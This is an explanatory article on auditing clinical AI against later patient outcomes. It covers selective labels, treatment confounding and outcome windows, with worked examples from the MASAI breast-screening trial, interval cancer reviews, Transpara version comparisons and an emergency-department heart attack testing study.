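# Using later patient outcomes to audit the decisions of clinical AI

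## Why later patient outcomes are used to judge clinical AI

Clinical AI is software that takes in a patient's images, records or words and returns a diagnosis, a risk score or advice. Developers usually test it against answers that experts give at the time. In an outcome audit, auditors wait to find out what happened to the patients, then compare that with what the software predicted and what clinicians did in response. The later outcome, such as a cancer, a hospital readmission or a death, serves as delayed ground truth, a fact about the patient against which auditors judge the earlier decision.

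*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* describes a proposed UK workflow in which software would report X-rays as normal without a human reading them, though clinicians could still ask a radiologist to look. The argument for it is largely about staffing, since the UK has a 30% shortfall in radiologists and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report.

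Suppose the software reports a 62-year-old smoker's X-ray as normal and his doctor sends him home. Nobody can be sure that day whether the report is correct. A radiologist could reread the image, but that only adds a second opinion on the same image, and radiologists miss tumours too. *Frequency of Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs (CXRs)* cites earlier work in which readers missed 19% of early lung cancers that appeared as nodules. What happens to the patient later can settle the question, or nearly settle it. If a CT scan four months later finds a large tumour exactly where the X-ray had a faint smudge, the report was wrong. If he stays well for two years, it was probably right.

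The index decision here is the report of "normal" together with what the doctor did in response. The outcome window is the period after that decision in which a cancer counts, and choosing its length takes judgement. A three-month window misses slow tumours that were already visible on the X-ray, while a five-year window includes tumours that did not exist when the man had his X-ray and counts them as the software's errors.

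### Where expert review runs out

For some kinds of prediction, the data have always included the outcome. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a surgical risk calculator that the American College of Surgeons built from the records of 1,414,006 patients at 393 hospitals. The hospitals had recorded deaths and complications, so the developers could check every prediction against what happened to the patient. The developers of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs had no such record, and they used the majority view of at least seven ophthalmologists instead.

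A majority view is a reasonable stand-in for truth where doctors mostly agree, but often they don't. HealthBench, OpenAI's test set of health conversations, includes 29,511 cases in which two or more physicians judged whether a model's answer met a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians split on 22.5% of them. The identity of the grader explained only 2.4% of the variance in the labels, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 of a percentage point. Recruiting better reviewers would therefore do little to reduce disagreement. The splits depended mostly on the particular case, and were far more common for borderline answers than for clearly good ones. The paper also cites a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' concordance was 75.3% overall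 and 48% for borderline atypia.

When graders disagree this often, their labels are consistent with a wide range of accuracies. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, calculated that range for 5,105 HealthBench cases about factual accuracy, each labeled by two clinicians and by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that acted as grader. All three gave the same label in 3,380 cases. In the other 1,725, at least one label was wrong, but there is no way to tell which from the labels alone. If GPT-4.1 was wrong in all of those cases, its accuracy was 66.2% and the clinicians' about 88%, whereas if it was right in all of them, its accuracy was 100% and theirs 78.5%. Both calculations assume that unanimous labels are correct.

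Counting a model's disagreements with reviewers as errors is most misleading when the model is about as good as the reviewers. When a weak model disagrees with them, the model is nearly always wrong, so the number of disagreements roughly matches the number of errors. But a strong model may disagree because the radiologist overlooked a nodule, and the scoring still counts this as the model's error. A model better than the panel would therefore lose marks in the cases where it outperformed the panel. Reviewers are also less independent when they can see the model's output. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy.

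Expert review is still useful because it can catch errors that patient outcomes may not reveal. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an AI-written visit note that leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. Most patients with such a note would not be harmed, so an audit of deaths might miss the error, but a clinician who compared the note with the conversation would notice it immediately. A judgement of the care given, rather than of what happened to the patient, is a process measure.

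### Three questions an auditor can ask

To check whether the system's predictions were accurate, an auditor needs a score and an outcome for each patient, and the patients must resemble those on whom clinicians will use the system. The auditor does not need to compare treatments.

The score and the outcome alone can't show whether the action was right for this patient, because a patient follows only one course of care. The man with the "normal" X-ray went home without a CT scan, so no record shows how he would have done with one. The auditor has to compare him with similar patients who did have a scan. This requires either detailed records of why doctors scanned some people and not others, or a trial that assigns the scan at random. Even a trial gives only an average for patients like him, so it can't show whether a scan would have helped him in particular.

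To judge whether using the system improved outcomes, an auditor must evaluate the whole arrangement, including the clinicians who follow or ignore the software and the CT queue that its flags lengthen. This requires outcomes from patients treated without the system, preferably during the same months and by random assignment. A hold-out group is a set of patients whose care the hospital deliberately keeps the model from influencing. The comparison does not need the model's scores for individual patients, and may need only a count of deaths in each group.

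A system can predict accurately and still harm people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients needless radiotherapy. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with good predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients who stood to benefit from it. They die sooner, which widens the survival gap the model relies on. Monitoring the model's ability to rank patients would therefore show good performance both before and after the centre began using it.

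The same researchers also prove, for their simplified setting, that if a model's predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after clinicians begin to act on it, then acting on it did not change outcomes, because any change would have caused a mismatch. *From algorithms to action* (2022) concludes that high accuracy, even in a prospective study, does not imply value for treatment decisions. A doctor choosing a treatment needs a prediction of what will happen under each option.

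### Measuring accuracy

One invented table is enough to define the usual measures. Imagine 10,000 chest X-rays, an outcome window of twelve months and complete follow-up.

| | Cancer within 12 months | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged the X-ray | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Software reported "normal" | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the software flagged, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it did not flag, here 8,910 of 9,900, or 90%. The second row matters most for the man sent home. Of the 8,930 unflagged patients in that row, 20 had cancer, or about one in 450.

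The software was right about 89.9% of patients overall, but that figure is of little use when the outcome is rare. Software that reported every X-ray as normal would be right 99% of the time and find no cancers. Abou Mrad and colleagues make the same point with two constructed sets of 100 AI-written notes. An automated grader misses five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms in each set, so it agrees with clinicians 90% of the time in both. But its sensitivity is 90% in the set with 50 unsafe notes and zero in the set with only five.

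Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the cut-off, the score at which the software raises a flag. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, the ability to rank patients with cancer above those without, and doesn't depend on a chosen cut-off. It is calculated by pairing each patient who had cancer with each patient who did not, which makes 990,000 pairs in the example, and taking the share of pairs in which the patient with cancer had the higher score. Ties count as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

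A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed rates. For example, about two in 100 patients assigned a 2% risk should turn out to have the outcome. A model can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated. If every score from a well-calibrated model were halved, the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUROC, would stay the same. But a doctor who orders a CT scan when the predicted risk is 2% or higher would then send home patients whose real risk is between 2% and 4%.

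### Notation

Let *X* stand for the patient's features (age, symptoms, images, laboratory results) and *S* for the score the model computes from them. The action *A* is 1 if the patient receives the extra test or treatment and 0 if not. The outcome *Y* is 1 if the event occurs within the outcome window. *R* is 1 if the auditor's data contain that patient's outcome and 0 if they don't.

Every patient has two potential outcomes. *Y*(1) is what would happen with the action, and *Y*(0) is what would happen without it. Only one of them occurs, depending on whether the action is taken, so *Y* = *Y*(*A*) and the other stays unknown.

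The accuracy question is then about P(*Y* = 1 | *S*), the rate of the outcome at a given score. Whether the action was right depends on the difference between *Y*(1) and *Y*(0), which an auditor can estimate only as an average over patients with similar features:

P(*Y*(1) = 1 | *X*) − P(*Y*(0) = 1 | *X*)

Each term is a counterfactual risk, the chance of the outcome had the patient received a stated course of care. If the outcome is bad, a negative difference favours acting. Evaluating the system as a whole means comparing the average of *Y* when clinicians have the software with its average when they do not, whatever mix of actions follows in either case.

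### Four obstacles

Labels are selective when an earlier decision to test or treat a patient determined whether the outcome was observed (*R* = 1). The auditor can then estimate P(*Y* = 1 | *S*, *R* = 1) but wants P(*Y* = 1 | *S*). Diagnostic researchers have long called this problem verification bias. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) tested three models that read electrocardiograms. The models had an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770 among patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation, but 0.381 to 0.478, worse than chance, among untested patients. Because the untested patients had no test result, the study used major cardiac events within 30 days as a substitute.

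Treatment confounding occurs when a model's output (*S*) influences treatment (*A*), and the treatment changes the patient's outcome (*Y*). If the model predicted *Y*(0), the outcome under usual care, a treated patient's record will contain *Y*(1), the outcome with treatment. A correct warning followed by successful treatment then looks like a false alarm.

Label delay is the time between a prediction and when the auditor learns the outcome, *Y*. While the outcome window is open, most of the recent patients have no known outcome (*R* = 0), and the few known outcomes are the ones that came early. By the time the rest arrive, the hospital may have changed the software.

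Patients are lost to follow-up, leaving *R* = 0, when they move, go to another hospital, cannot be reached or are not linked to the right record. An auditor who enters *Y* = 0 for these patients makes a "normal" report look safer than it was. Leaving them out also makes the report look safer than it was if they fared worse than the patients who were followed.

The invented table assumed that none of these applied. In a real audit, its least reliable number would be the 20 missed cancers. Doctors send flagged patients for a CT scan and send the others home, where a cancer is found only if symptoms bring the patient back. The true number of misses could therefore be higher than 20, which would make the true sensitivity lower than 80%.

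Several obstacles can affect the same case. After a cardiac arrest, doctors sometimes withdraw life support from patients they do not expect to recover. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) treats this as a form of selective labels, because the treatment decision determines which patients have an observable recovery outcome. If a model's prediction of a poor outcome contributed to the withdrawal, the prediction is also counted as correct when the patient dies, and nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered with continued support.

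### How often anyone checks

Published checks against patient outcomes are rare. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), a review in PLOS Digital Health, covers every AI-enabled device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. It linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials. Of those 34 devices, 12 had posted results, 12 had a peer-reviewed publication, and three (0.2% of all devices) had a trial whose primary endpoint was patient-centred, a category that covers death, major illness, quality of life and the ability to function. Of the 34 trials, 28 had diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate as the primary endpoint. Most devices reach the US market by the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show "substantial equivalence"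 to an existing device but not to run a prospective trial.

The reviewers compiled their list of devices from the FDA's public database and a catalogue that the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute maintains. They ran an automated PubMed search that combined device and manufacturer names with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also scraped trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages and searched PubMed for papers containing those numbers.

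This method finds a trial if its registration number appears in the clearance papers, so it can easily miss one that began after clearance. The reviewers acknowledge that they did not search systematically for unregistered studies, had no access to manufacturers' private work, and could not open some FDA summaries in full. None of the 34 trials was run solely in one country outside the United States, although the review's reference list includes MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening, a field where cancers that appear between screenings provide a later check. The reviewers also classified trials by primary endpoint, so a trial that counted deaths only as a secondary endpoint would not be among the three. Their breakdown of the 34 "prospective" trials lists four as retrospective. Three is best taken as a minimum. The count also cannot establish that AI products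 are worse tested than other equipment, because the review had no comparison group of devices without AI.

Other searches had similar results. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and 2023 and found six with a randomised trial, though it also relied on the FDA's summaries and so misses some of what they leave out. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases of medical literature up to 28 February 2026. They found 18 studies or reports that evaluated clinical AI after its development, and only some of those followed a system in live use. Their search excluded preprints and hospitals' internal reports. The difficulty with evaluations of language models is the standard they use. Kaul and Khurshid examined 789 published evaluations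 that nominally dealt with treatment, and 702 of them treated a guideline or somebody's opinion as the correct answer.

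## Interval cancers in AI-supported breast screening

Breast screening is a partial exception, because screening programmes were counting the cancers they missed long before they had AI to test. Each woman has a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and radiologists either recall her for further tests or send her a normal result. If she is diagnosed with breast cancer after a normal result and before her next screening is due, the programme records an interval cancer. Most interval cancers are invasive tumours found through symptoms. Houssami and Hunter (2017), in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, report that interval cancers are on average more dangerous than cancers found by screening and have a similar outlook to cancers in unscreened women.

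Programmes need this count because their labels are selective. Recalled women have further tests, but a tumour that the readers missed is usually found only once it causes symptoms. Interval cancers therefore serve as the programme's false negatives, like the 20 missed cancers in the invented table of chest X-rays.

The number of interval cancers only roughly matches the number of cancers that readers missed. It includes some tumours that are newer than the mammogram and leaves out slow ones that readers missed and the next screening found. The choice of outcome window can therefore change the results greatly. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography software on stored images of 115,973 women whom five UK services had screened in 2015 and 2016. They followed the women's records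 for 39 months, long enough to include the next three-yearly screening. The original screening had found 876 cancers, another 336 appeared in the interval, and the next screening found 789. The software's sensitivity was 91.3% for the first group alone. For all three groups combined it was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each image. The 54.1% figure is too low because some of the later cancers weren't yet present at the original screening, while the 91.3% figure leaves out every cancer that the radiologists missed.

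Interval cancer rates also depend on how each programme records cases. Programmes differ in whether they count in-situ cancers (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), how they classify cancers in women whom doctors recalled and wrongly cleared, and how completely cancer registries report cases to them. Houssami and Hunter found published rates between 7.0 and 49.3 interval cancers per 10,000 screens and advise against comparing programmes. A randomised trial avoids most of these differences because the same rules and registries apply to both groups.

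### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is the largest test of this kind. Between 12 April 2021 and 7 December 2022, a team under Kristina Lång of Lund University randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups, and later excluded 19 of them. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in much of Europe. In the other group, Transpara, a commercial AI program, first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious spots on the images.

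The index decision depended on the software, the rule for assigning one or two readers, and the radiologists who decided whom to recall. MASAI's results can be used to evaluate this whole arrangement, with the control group as a hold-out group, but not the software alone. Women in both groups had the same kind of appointment, so they had equal reason to report a lump later.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the control group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. Follow-up ran until the next screening round, or for two years after a woman's last scheduled screening.

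The main analysis tested whether AI-supported reading was acceptably safe, which is a less demanding standard than being better. The protocol set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, meaning that the interval cancer rate could be up to a fifth higher than in the control group. Researchers usually accept such a margin when the new method has some other advantage, and here AI support cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading passed because the entire interval was below the limit of 1.20. But the same interval is consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports an absolute difference of 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

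It was a narrow pass. When events are rare, the precision of a ratio depends on the number of events and hardly at all on the number of women. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

√(1/*a* + 1/*b*)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of interval cancers in the two groups. For 82 and 93 this comes to 0.151. Dividing and multiplying 0.88 by e^(1.96 × 0.151), which is about 1.35, gives back the published limits of 0.65 and 1.18. By the same approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit past 1.20. Equal rates in the two groups would have failed the test as well, with an upper limit of about 1.34.

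Gommers and colleagues also compared sensitivity, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without (p = 0.031), and specificity, which was 98.5% in both groups (p = 0.88). Sensitivity was higher with AI across age groups and levels of breast density. In extremely dense breasts, where tumours are hardest to see, it was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

The researchers reported the tumour types among the interval cancers only "descriptively", without testing the differences. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), fewer that were T2 or larger, meaning more than 2 cm across (38 against 48), and fewer of the subtypes other than luminal A, which is usually the least aggressive (43 against 59). Lund University's announcement described the last difference as "27 percent fewer aggressive subtypes". The percentage matches the counts, but if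 AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in somewhat more than one trial in ten. A large, invasive, aggressive tumour is also counted in all three comparisons, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. The announcement's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", goes further than the results support, because the overall fall in interval cancers may be due to chance and many interval cancers are not cancers that screening missed.

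### Where the extra sensitivity came from

Calculating sensitivity requires both the interval cancers and the cancers found at screening, which the trial's 2025 detection paper reports. According to that paper's counts, as given in Healthcare in Europe's *Trial results surpass expectations*, screening found cancer in 338 women with AI support, 270 of whom had invasive cancer, and in 262 women without AI support, 217 of whom had invasive cancer.

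| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen-detected cancers | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 338 ÷ 420 = 80.5% | 262 ÷ 355 = 73.8% |

Both percentages match the published ones. Subtracting the invasive cases leaves the in-situ cancers, with 68 screen-detected and 7 interval cancers in the AI group, and 45 and 4 in the control group. These counts give sensitivities of 90.7% and 91.8%, the same figures Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Readers with AI found about 50% more of these early lesions, but their sensitivity for them was slightly lower.

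Most of the overall gain in sensitivity came from detecting more cancers at screening. The AI group had 76 more screen-detected cancers but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 338 ÷ 431, or 78.4%, achieving about two-thirds of the actual improvement.

This would be a problem if many of the extra cancers were harmless. Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have troubled the woman in her lifetime. She gains nothing from the diagnosis and may have surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry because of it. A reading method that found everything the control group's radiologists found, plus 76 harmless tumours, would also have a sensitivity of 78.4%, but 76 women would be worse off. Specificity would not reveal this harm, because a pathologist would confirm that each tumour was cancer, so none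 would count as a false positive. Some programmes instead report the interval cancer ratio, which is the share of all cancers that appear between screenings. It equals 100% minus this sensitivity, so it has the same weakness.

Nobody yet knows how many of the extra cancers in MASAI were harmless. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, but by the end of follow-up the AI group had 420 diagnoses and the control group 355. The surplus of 65 is a mix of chance, harmless tumours, and dangerous ones that will surface later in the control group. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favours early detection of dangerous tumours as the explanation, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is weak evidence, since a harmless tumour would probably be small and free of spread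 too. The lower count of aggressive interval cancers is better evidence of a real benefit, although that comparison is untested.

Lång told Allegretto that her team plans to study the next screening round and, in the longer term, the incidence of advanced cancers. If AI found tumours early, radiologists should find more cancers in the control group than in the AI group at the next round, provided that they read both groups' mammograms in the same way. This difference would show that the AI group's diagnoses came earlier, but it would not rule out overdiagnosis, because radiologists without AI might have found the same harmless tumours two years later. Fewer advanced cancers in the AI group would be much stronger evidence of benefit. Fewer deaths from breast cancer would be the strongest evidence, but such deaths are rarer than interval cancers and can come a decade or more after the mammogram.

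### Re-reading the old mammograms

The interval cancer count includes both tumours that a reader overlooked and tumours that weren't there at screening. To tell them apart, radiologists compare the screening mammogram with the images from the time of diagnosis. They call the case a true interval cancer if the screening mammogram shows nothing, a minimal-signs case if it shows something too faint to justify a recall, and a missed cancer, or false negative, if the tumour was clear enough that the woman should have been recalled for tests. Some reviewers add a category for tumours that remain invisible on a mammogram even at diagnosis. Houssami and Hunter put the missed share at roughly 20–25%. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, classed 37 of 119 Swiss cases (31.1%) as potentially missed.

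These shares depend heavily on what the re-readers know. A slight density that a radiologist would normally pass over looks suspicious once she knows that a tumour grew there. *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005) measured this effect in Norway by having six radiologists review the same 231 interval cancers under several designs. Reading individually, they classed 19.9% as missed when they did not know which women had cancer and 35.9% when they did. Under the strictest rule, which required a score of "probably malignant" or higher, three cancers (1.3%) counted as missed.

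Even a blinded reader usually knows that she is taking part in a review. *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers* (Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne, 2006) avoided this problem by disguising old films and adding them to radiologists' daily work one at a time. The radiologists classed 3 of 21 interval cancers as missed, compared with 6 of the same 21 in the usual kind of review. The sample was very small, but a larger review, *Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm* (McCann, 1999), found a difference in the same direction. Its reviewers classed 12–15% of 59 interval cancers as missed when the films were mixed with 416 others, and 25–27% when they saw only interval cancers. One screening unit flagged almost as many cases for the wrong area or the wrong breast as for the correct area.

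One way to reduce hindsight bias is to have reviewers read the examinations before they learn the outcomes. *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* describes a Norwegian review in which five radiologists first read 110 examinations without knowing the outcomes. The 53 that all five scored as negative were classed as true negatives without further discussion, and the other 57 went to a second review that included the diagnostic images and pathology results. Under this design, knowing the outcome can't lead reviewers to class a tumour as missed if nobody saw it in the blind reading, but it can still influence how they judge the doubtful cases.

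The later diagnosis does not influence the score that software gives an old mammogram, but a high score may still have nothing to do with the cancer. The version of Transpara in MASAI gives its top score to about one in ten examinations, so about one in ten interval cancers would get that score by chance. Checking the location of each flag helps identify these coincidences. The Google software flagged 25.0% of the interval cancers in the UK images, and Kelly and colleagues found that 88.0% of those flags were in the correct breast but only 58.1% were on the precise lesion. If the 58.1% rate held throughout, the software located the actual tumour in about 15% of interval cancers.

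A correct mark helps only if the radiologist also accepts it. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) examined 46 interval cancers that followed screening with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. A newer version of Transpara marked the right spot in 16 cases and the wrong one in 11. Only 10 of the 46 cancers (22%) were both correctly marked and, in the radiologists' judgement, visible enough that screening might have caught them. The radiologists knew where each cancer was, so even 10 may be an overestimate. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* found a similar gap with an earlier version. Of 120 interval cancers with the top score, the software had marked 93 in the right place, but reviewers classed only 25 of the 120 as both correctly marked and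 possibly visible at the time.

Early hopes for AI came from retrospective studies of this sort. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) applied a similar system to the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a scoping review, summarises the results. The software gave 143 of the cases its top score, and 83 of those were correctly marked and showed at least minimal signs of a tumour, a potential 19.3% reduction in interval cancers. The potential reduction fell to 11.2% if the software could flag only 4% of women for recall, and to 4.7% if it could flag only 1%. All of these estimates assume that a radiologist would act on every correct mark. MASAI, which involved real radiologists, found 12%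 fewer interval cancers, with a confidence interval wide enough to include all three estimates.

The MASAI team is now re-reading its own interval cancers, Lång told Allegretto. Hindsight will inflate the number of misses there too. But if the reviewers don't know which group each woman was in, it should inflate both groups' numbers by a similar proportion, so comparing the groups would still be useful.

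### The cost of waiting

Interval cancers are rare, and the MASAI trial recorded only 175 among more than 100,000 women. If AI-supported reading does lower the rate from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group, about eleven times the size of MASAI, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For comparison, Norway's national programme screens about 250,000 women a year.

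Interval cancer results also take years to arrive. In the MASAI trial, they came nearly five years after the first woman joined. The team already had a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women by 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives its detection rates as 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without (p = 0.052), with false positives at 1.5% in both groups. That was enough to show that detection had probably not fallen.

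MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. Version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, the month the last women to join completed two years of follow-up. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations, for which they already knew the outcomes.

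| Examinations with the top score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers (737) | 642 (87.1%) | 689 (93.5%) |
| Interval cancers (200) | 90 (45.0%) | 89 (44.5%) |
| False-positive recalls (3,071) | 774 (25.2%) | 963 (31.4%) |
| All examinations (117,709) | 11,963 (10.1%) | 12,605 (10.7%) |

The new version was clearly better on screen-detected cancers, which radiologists had already found without AI, but no better on the cancers they had missed. It also gave its top score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled needlessly. An audit that used only screen-detected cancers, whose labels arrive within weeks, would have shown only the improvement. Larsen and colleagues suggest that any software may be limited in how many interval cancers it can find, because many of them leave nothing visible on the earlier mammogram.

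The totals for interval cancers were nearly identical, but many individual scores changed. Version 2.1 raised 23 of the 200 to the top score and lowered 24 others from it. Under MASAI's rule, one radiologist instead of two would read the mammograms of those 24 women. Whether that would matter depends on what the single radiologist saw and did, which can't be determined from stored images because they show only how the scores changed.

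Changing the settings can alter how AI-supported screening works even when the software version stays the same. In November 2021, the screening programme in the Capital Region of Denmark began sending examinations with scores up to 5 to a single reader. *Early indicators of the impact of using AI in mammography* records that the programme raised this limit to 7 on 3 May 2022, so a single year's audit included women screened under two different limits. Kelly and colleagues installed the Google software at 12 London sites in 2023, without letting it affect care, and used a cut-off they had chosen using images from 2016. In the first weeks, the software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader, so the team had to reset the cut-off.

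Many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening, according to Lund University. A region that installs version 2.1 has good reason to expect more screen-detected cancers than with version 1.7. But there is no trial evidence on interval cancers for version 2.1, and MASAI's margin was too small to assume that its result also applies to this version.

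## Heart attack testing: judging a model when only tested patients have results

Every woman in a breast screening programme has a mammogram, and most of the dangerous cancers that readers miss are diagnosed later. Emergency departments know much less about the heart attacks they miss, because doctors send a small minority of patients for the test that can confirm one and the rest go home without a result.

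Mullainathan and Obermeyer's *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022) shows how much an auditor can still learn from records in which only tested patients have results. The study is mainly about doctors' decisions, and nobody used its model to treat patients, but an auditor of a model that advised doctors whom to test would face the same gaps in the data.

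Doctors testing for a heart attack are looking for a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, can raise suspicion of a blockage, as can a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, but neither can confirm it. To confirm it, a cardiologist performs a catheterisation, in which she passes an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and looks for the blockage on X-ray. Some patients first have a stress test, which monitors the heart while exercise or a drug makes it work harder. If the cardiologist finds a blockage, she usually opens it during the catheterisation with a stent, a small metal tube.

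The data cover 246,265 visits by 129,859 patients to one large urban hospital between January 2010 and May 2015. Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterisation within ten days of 2.9% of visits. Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted a test as positive if the patient had a stent or bypass surgery in those ten days, which happened after 14.6% of tests. This label partly reflects the cardiologist's judgement, since a cardiologist who places stents too readily will cause some patients without dangerous blockages to be counted as positive.

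The model combined decision trees with a regression and used 16,405 variables, all available when the patient arrived, including age, the main symptom, and two years of earlier diagnoses and laboratory results. The researchers trained it on three-quarters of the patients and checked it on the remaining quarter, which included 1,784 tests. They divided these tests into fifths by predicted risk.

| Predicted risk | Positive tests | Cost of testing per life-year gained | Share of all patients at this risk whom doctors tested |
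|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest fifth | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

The model ranked the tested patients well, and its rankings showed that many tests were wasteful. Testing cost $89,714 per life-year on average, below a common US limit of $150,000, but 62% of the tests exceeded that limit. Selective labels do not undermine this finding, because every patient it concerns had a test.

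The last column is harder to interpret. Doctors did not test 61.7% of the highest-risk group, but the model's high scores for those patients do not show that the doctors were wrong.

### What the doctor saw and the model did not

If the model's scores were right for everyone, testing the untested high-risk patients in the final quarter of the data would have produced 2,738 more positives, in addition to the 266 doctors had found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider a tenfold shortfall implausible, and they attribute the high estimate to the model's training data, which included results only for patients doctors had chosen to test. Doctors had made those choices partly using information missing from the records.

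Here *Y* = 1 if a test would be positive. The true risk for patients with recorded features *X* is a weighted average over the tested and the untested:

P(*Y* = 1 | *X*) = P(tested | *X*) × P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, tested) + P(untested | *X*) × P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, untested)

The records supply every term except the last. An auditor who uses only tested patients is assuming that P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, tested) equals P(*Y* = 1 | *X*). This holds only if, among patients with the same *X*, testing doesn't depend on anything unrecorded that also predicts a blockage, such as how pale the patient looks or how much pain he seems to be in. Testing may still depend on things unrelated to the blockage, such as a coin toss.

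Without that assumption, the records leave a wide range for the share of patients who would test positive if everyone were tested. In the highest-risk group, doctors tested 38.3% of patients and 42.9% of those tests were positive, so the share is at least 16.4%. If every untested patient also had a blockage, it would be 78.1%. In the lowest-risk group, where doctors tested 1.2% of patients, the range runs from almost zero to almost 99%.

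Suppose two 60-year-old diabetic men with chest pain have identical records, and the model gives them the same high score. One is grey and sweating and has an abnormal ECG, so the doctor sends him for catheterisation. The other has a normal ECG and his chest hurts when the doctor presses on it, so she sends him home. If hardly any patients like the second man have a cardiac event in the following month, the doctor probably used information the model lacked. In that case, the model's score was too high for him, though it may have been accurate for the men doctors tested.

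Mullainathan and Obermeyer could check this explanation directly because some patients had ECG recordings that the main model did not use. Several features of the recordings predicted both whether the doctor ordered a test and whether the test was positive, even among patients with the same score. Adding the recordings to the model lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of these patients, and for all the highest-risk untested patients.

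A low event rate among untested patients is therefore weak evidence that the doctors missed nothing or that the model is useless. The doctors may have correctly judged those patients safe, or some blockages may have caused no recorded harm within the outcome window. A high event rate is much more informative, because if the doctors had good private reasons to think their patients safe, few of those patients should die or return with heart damage.

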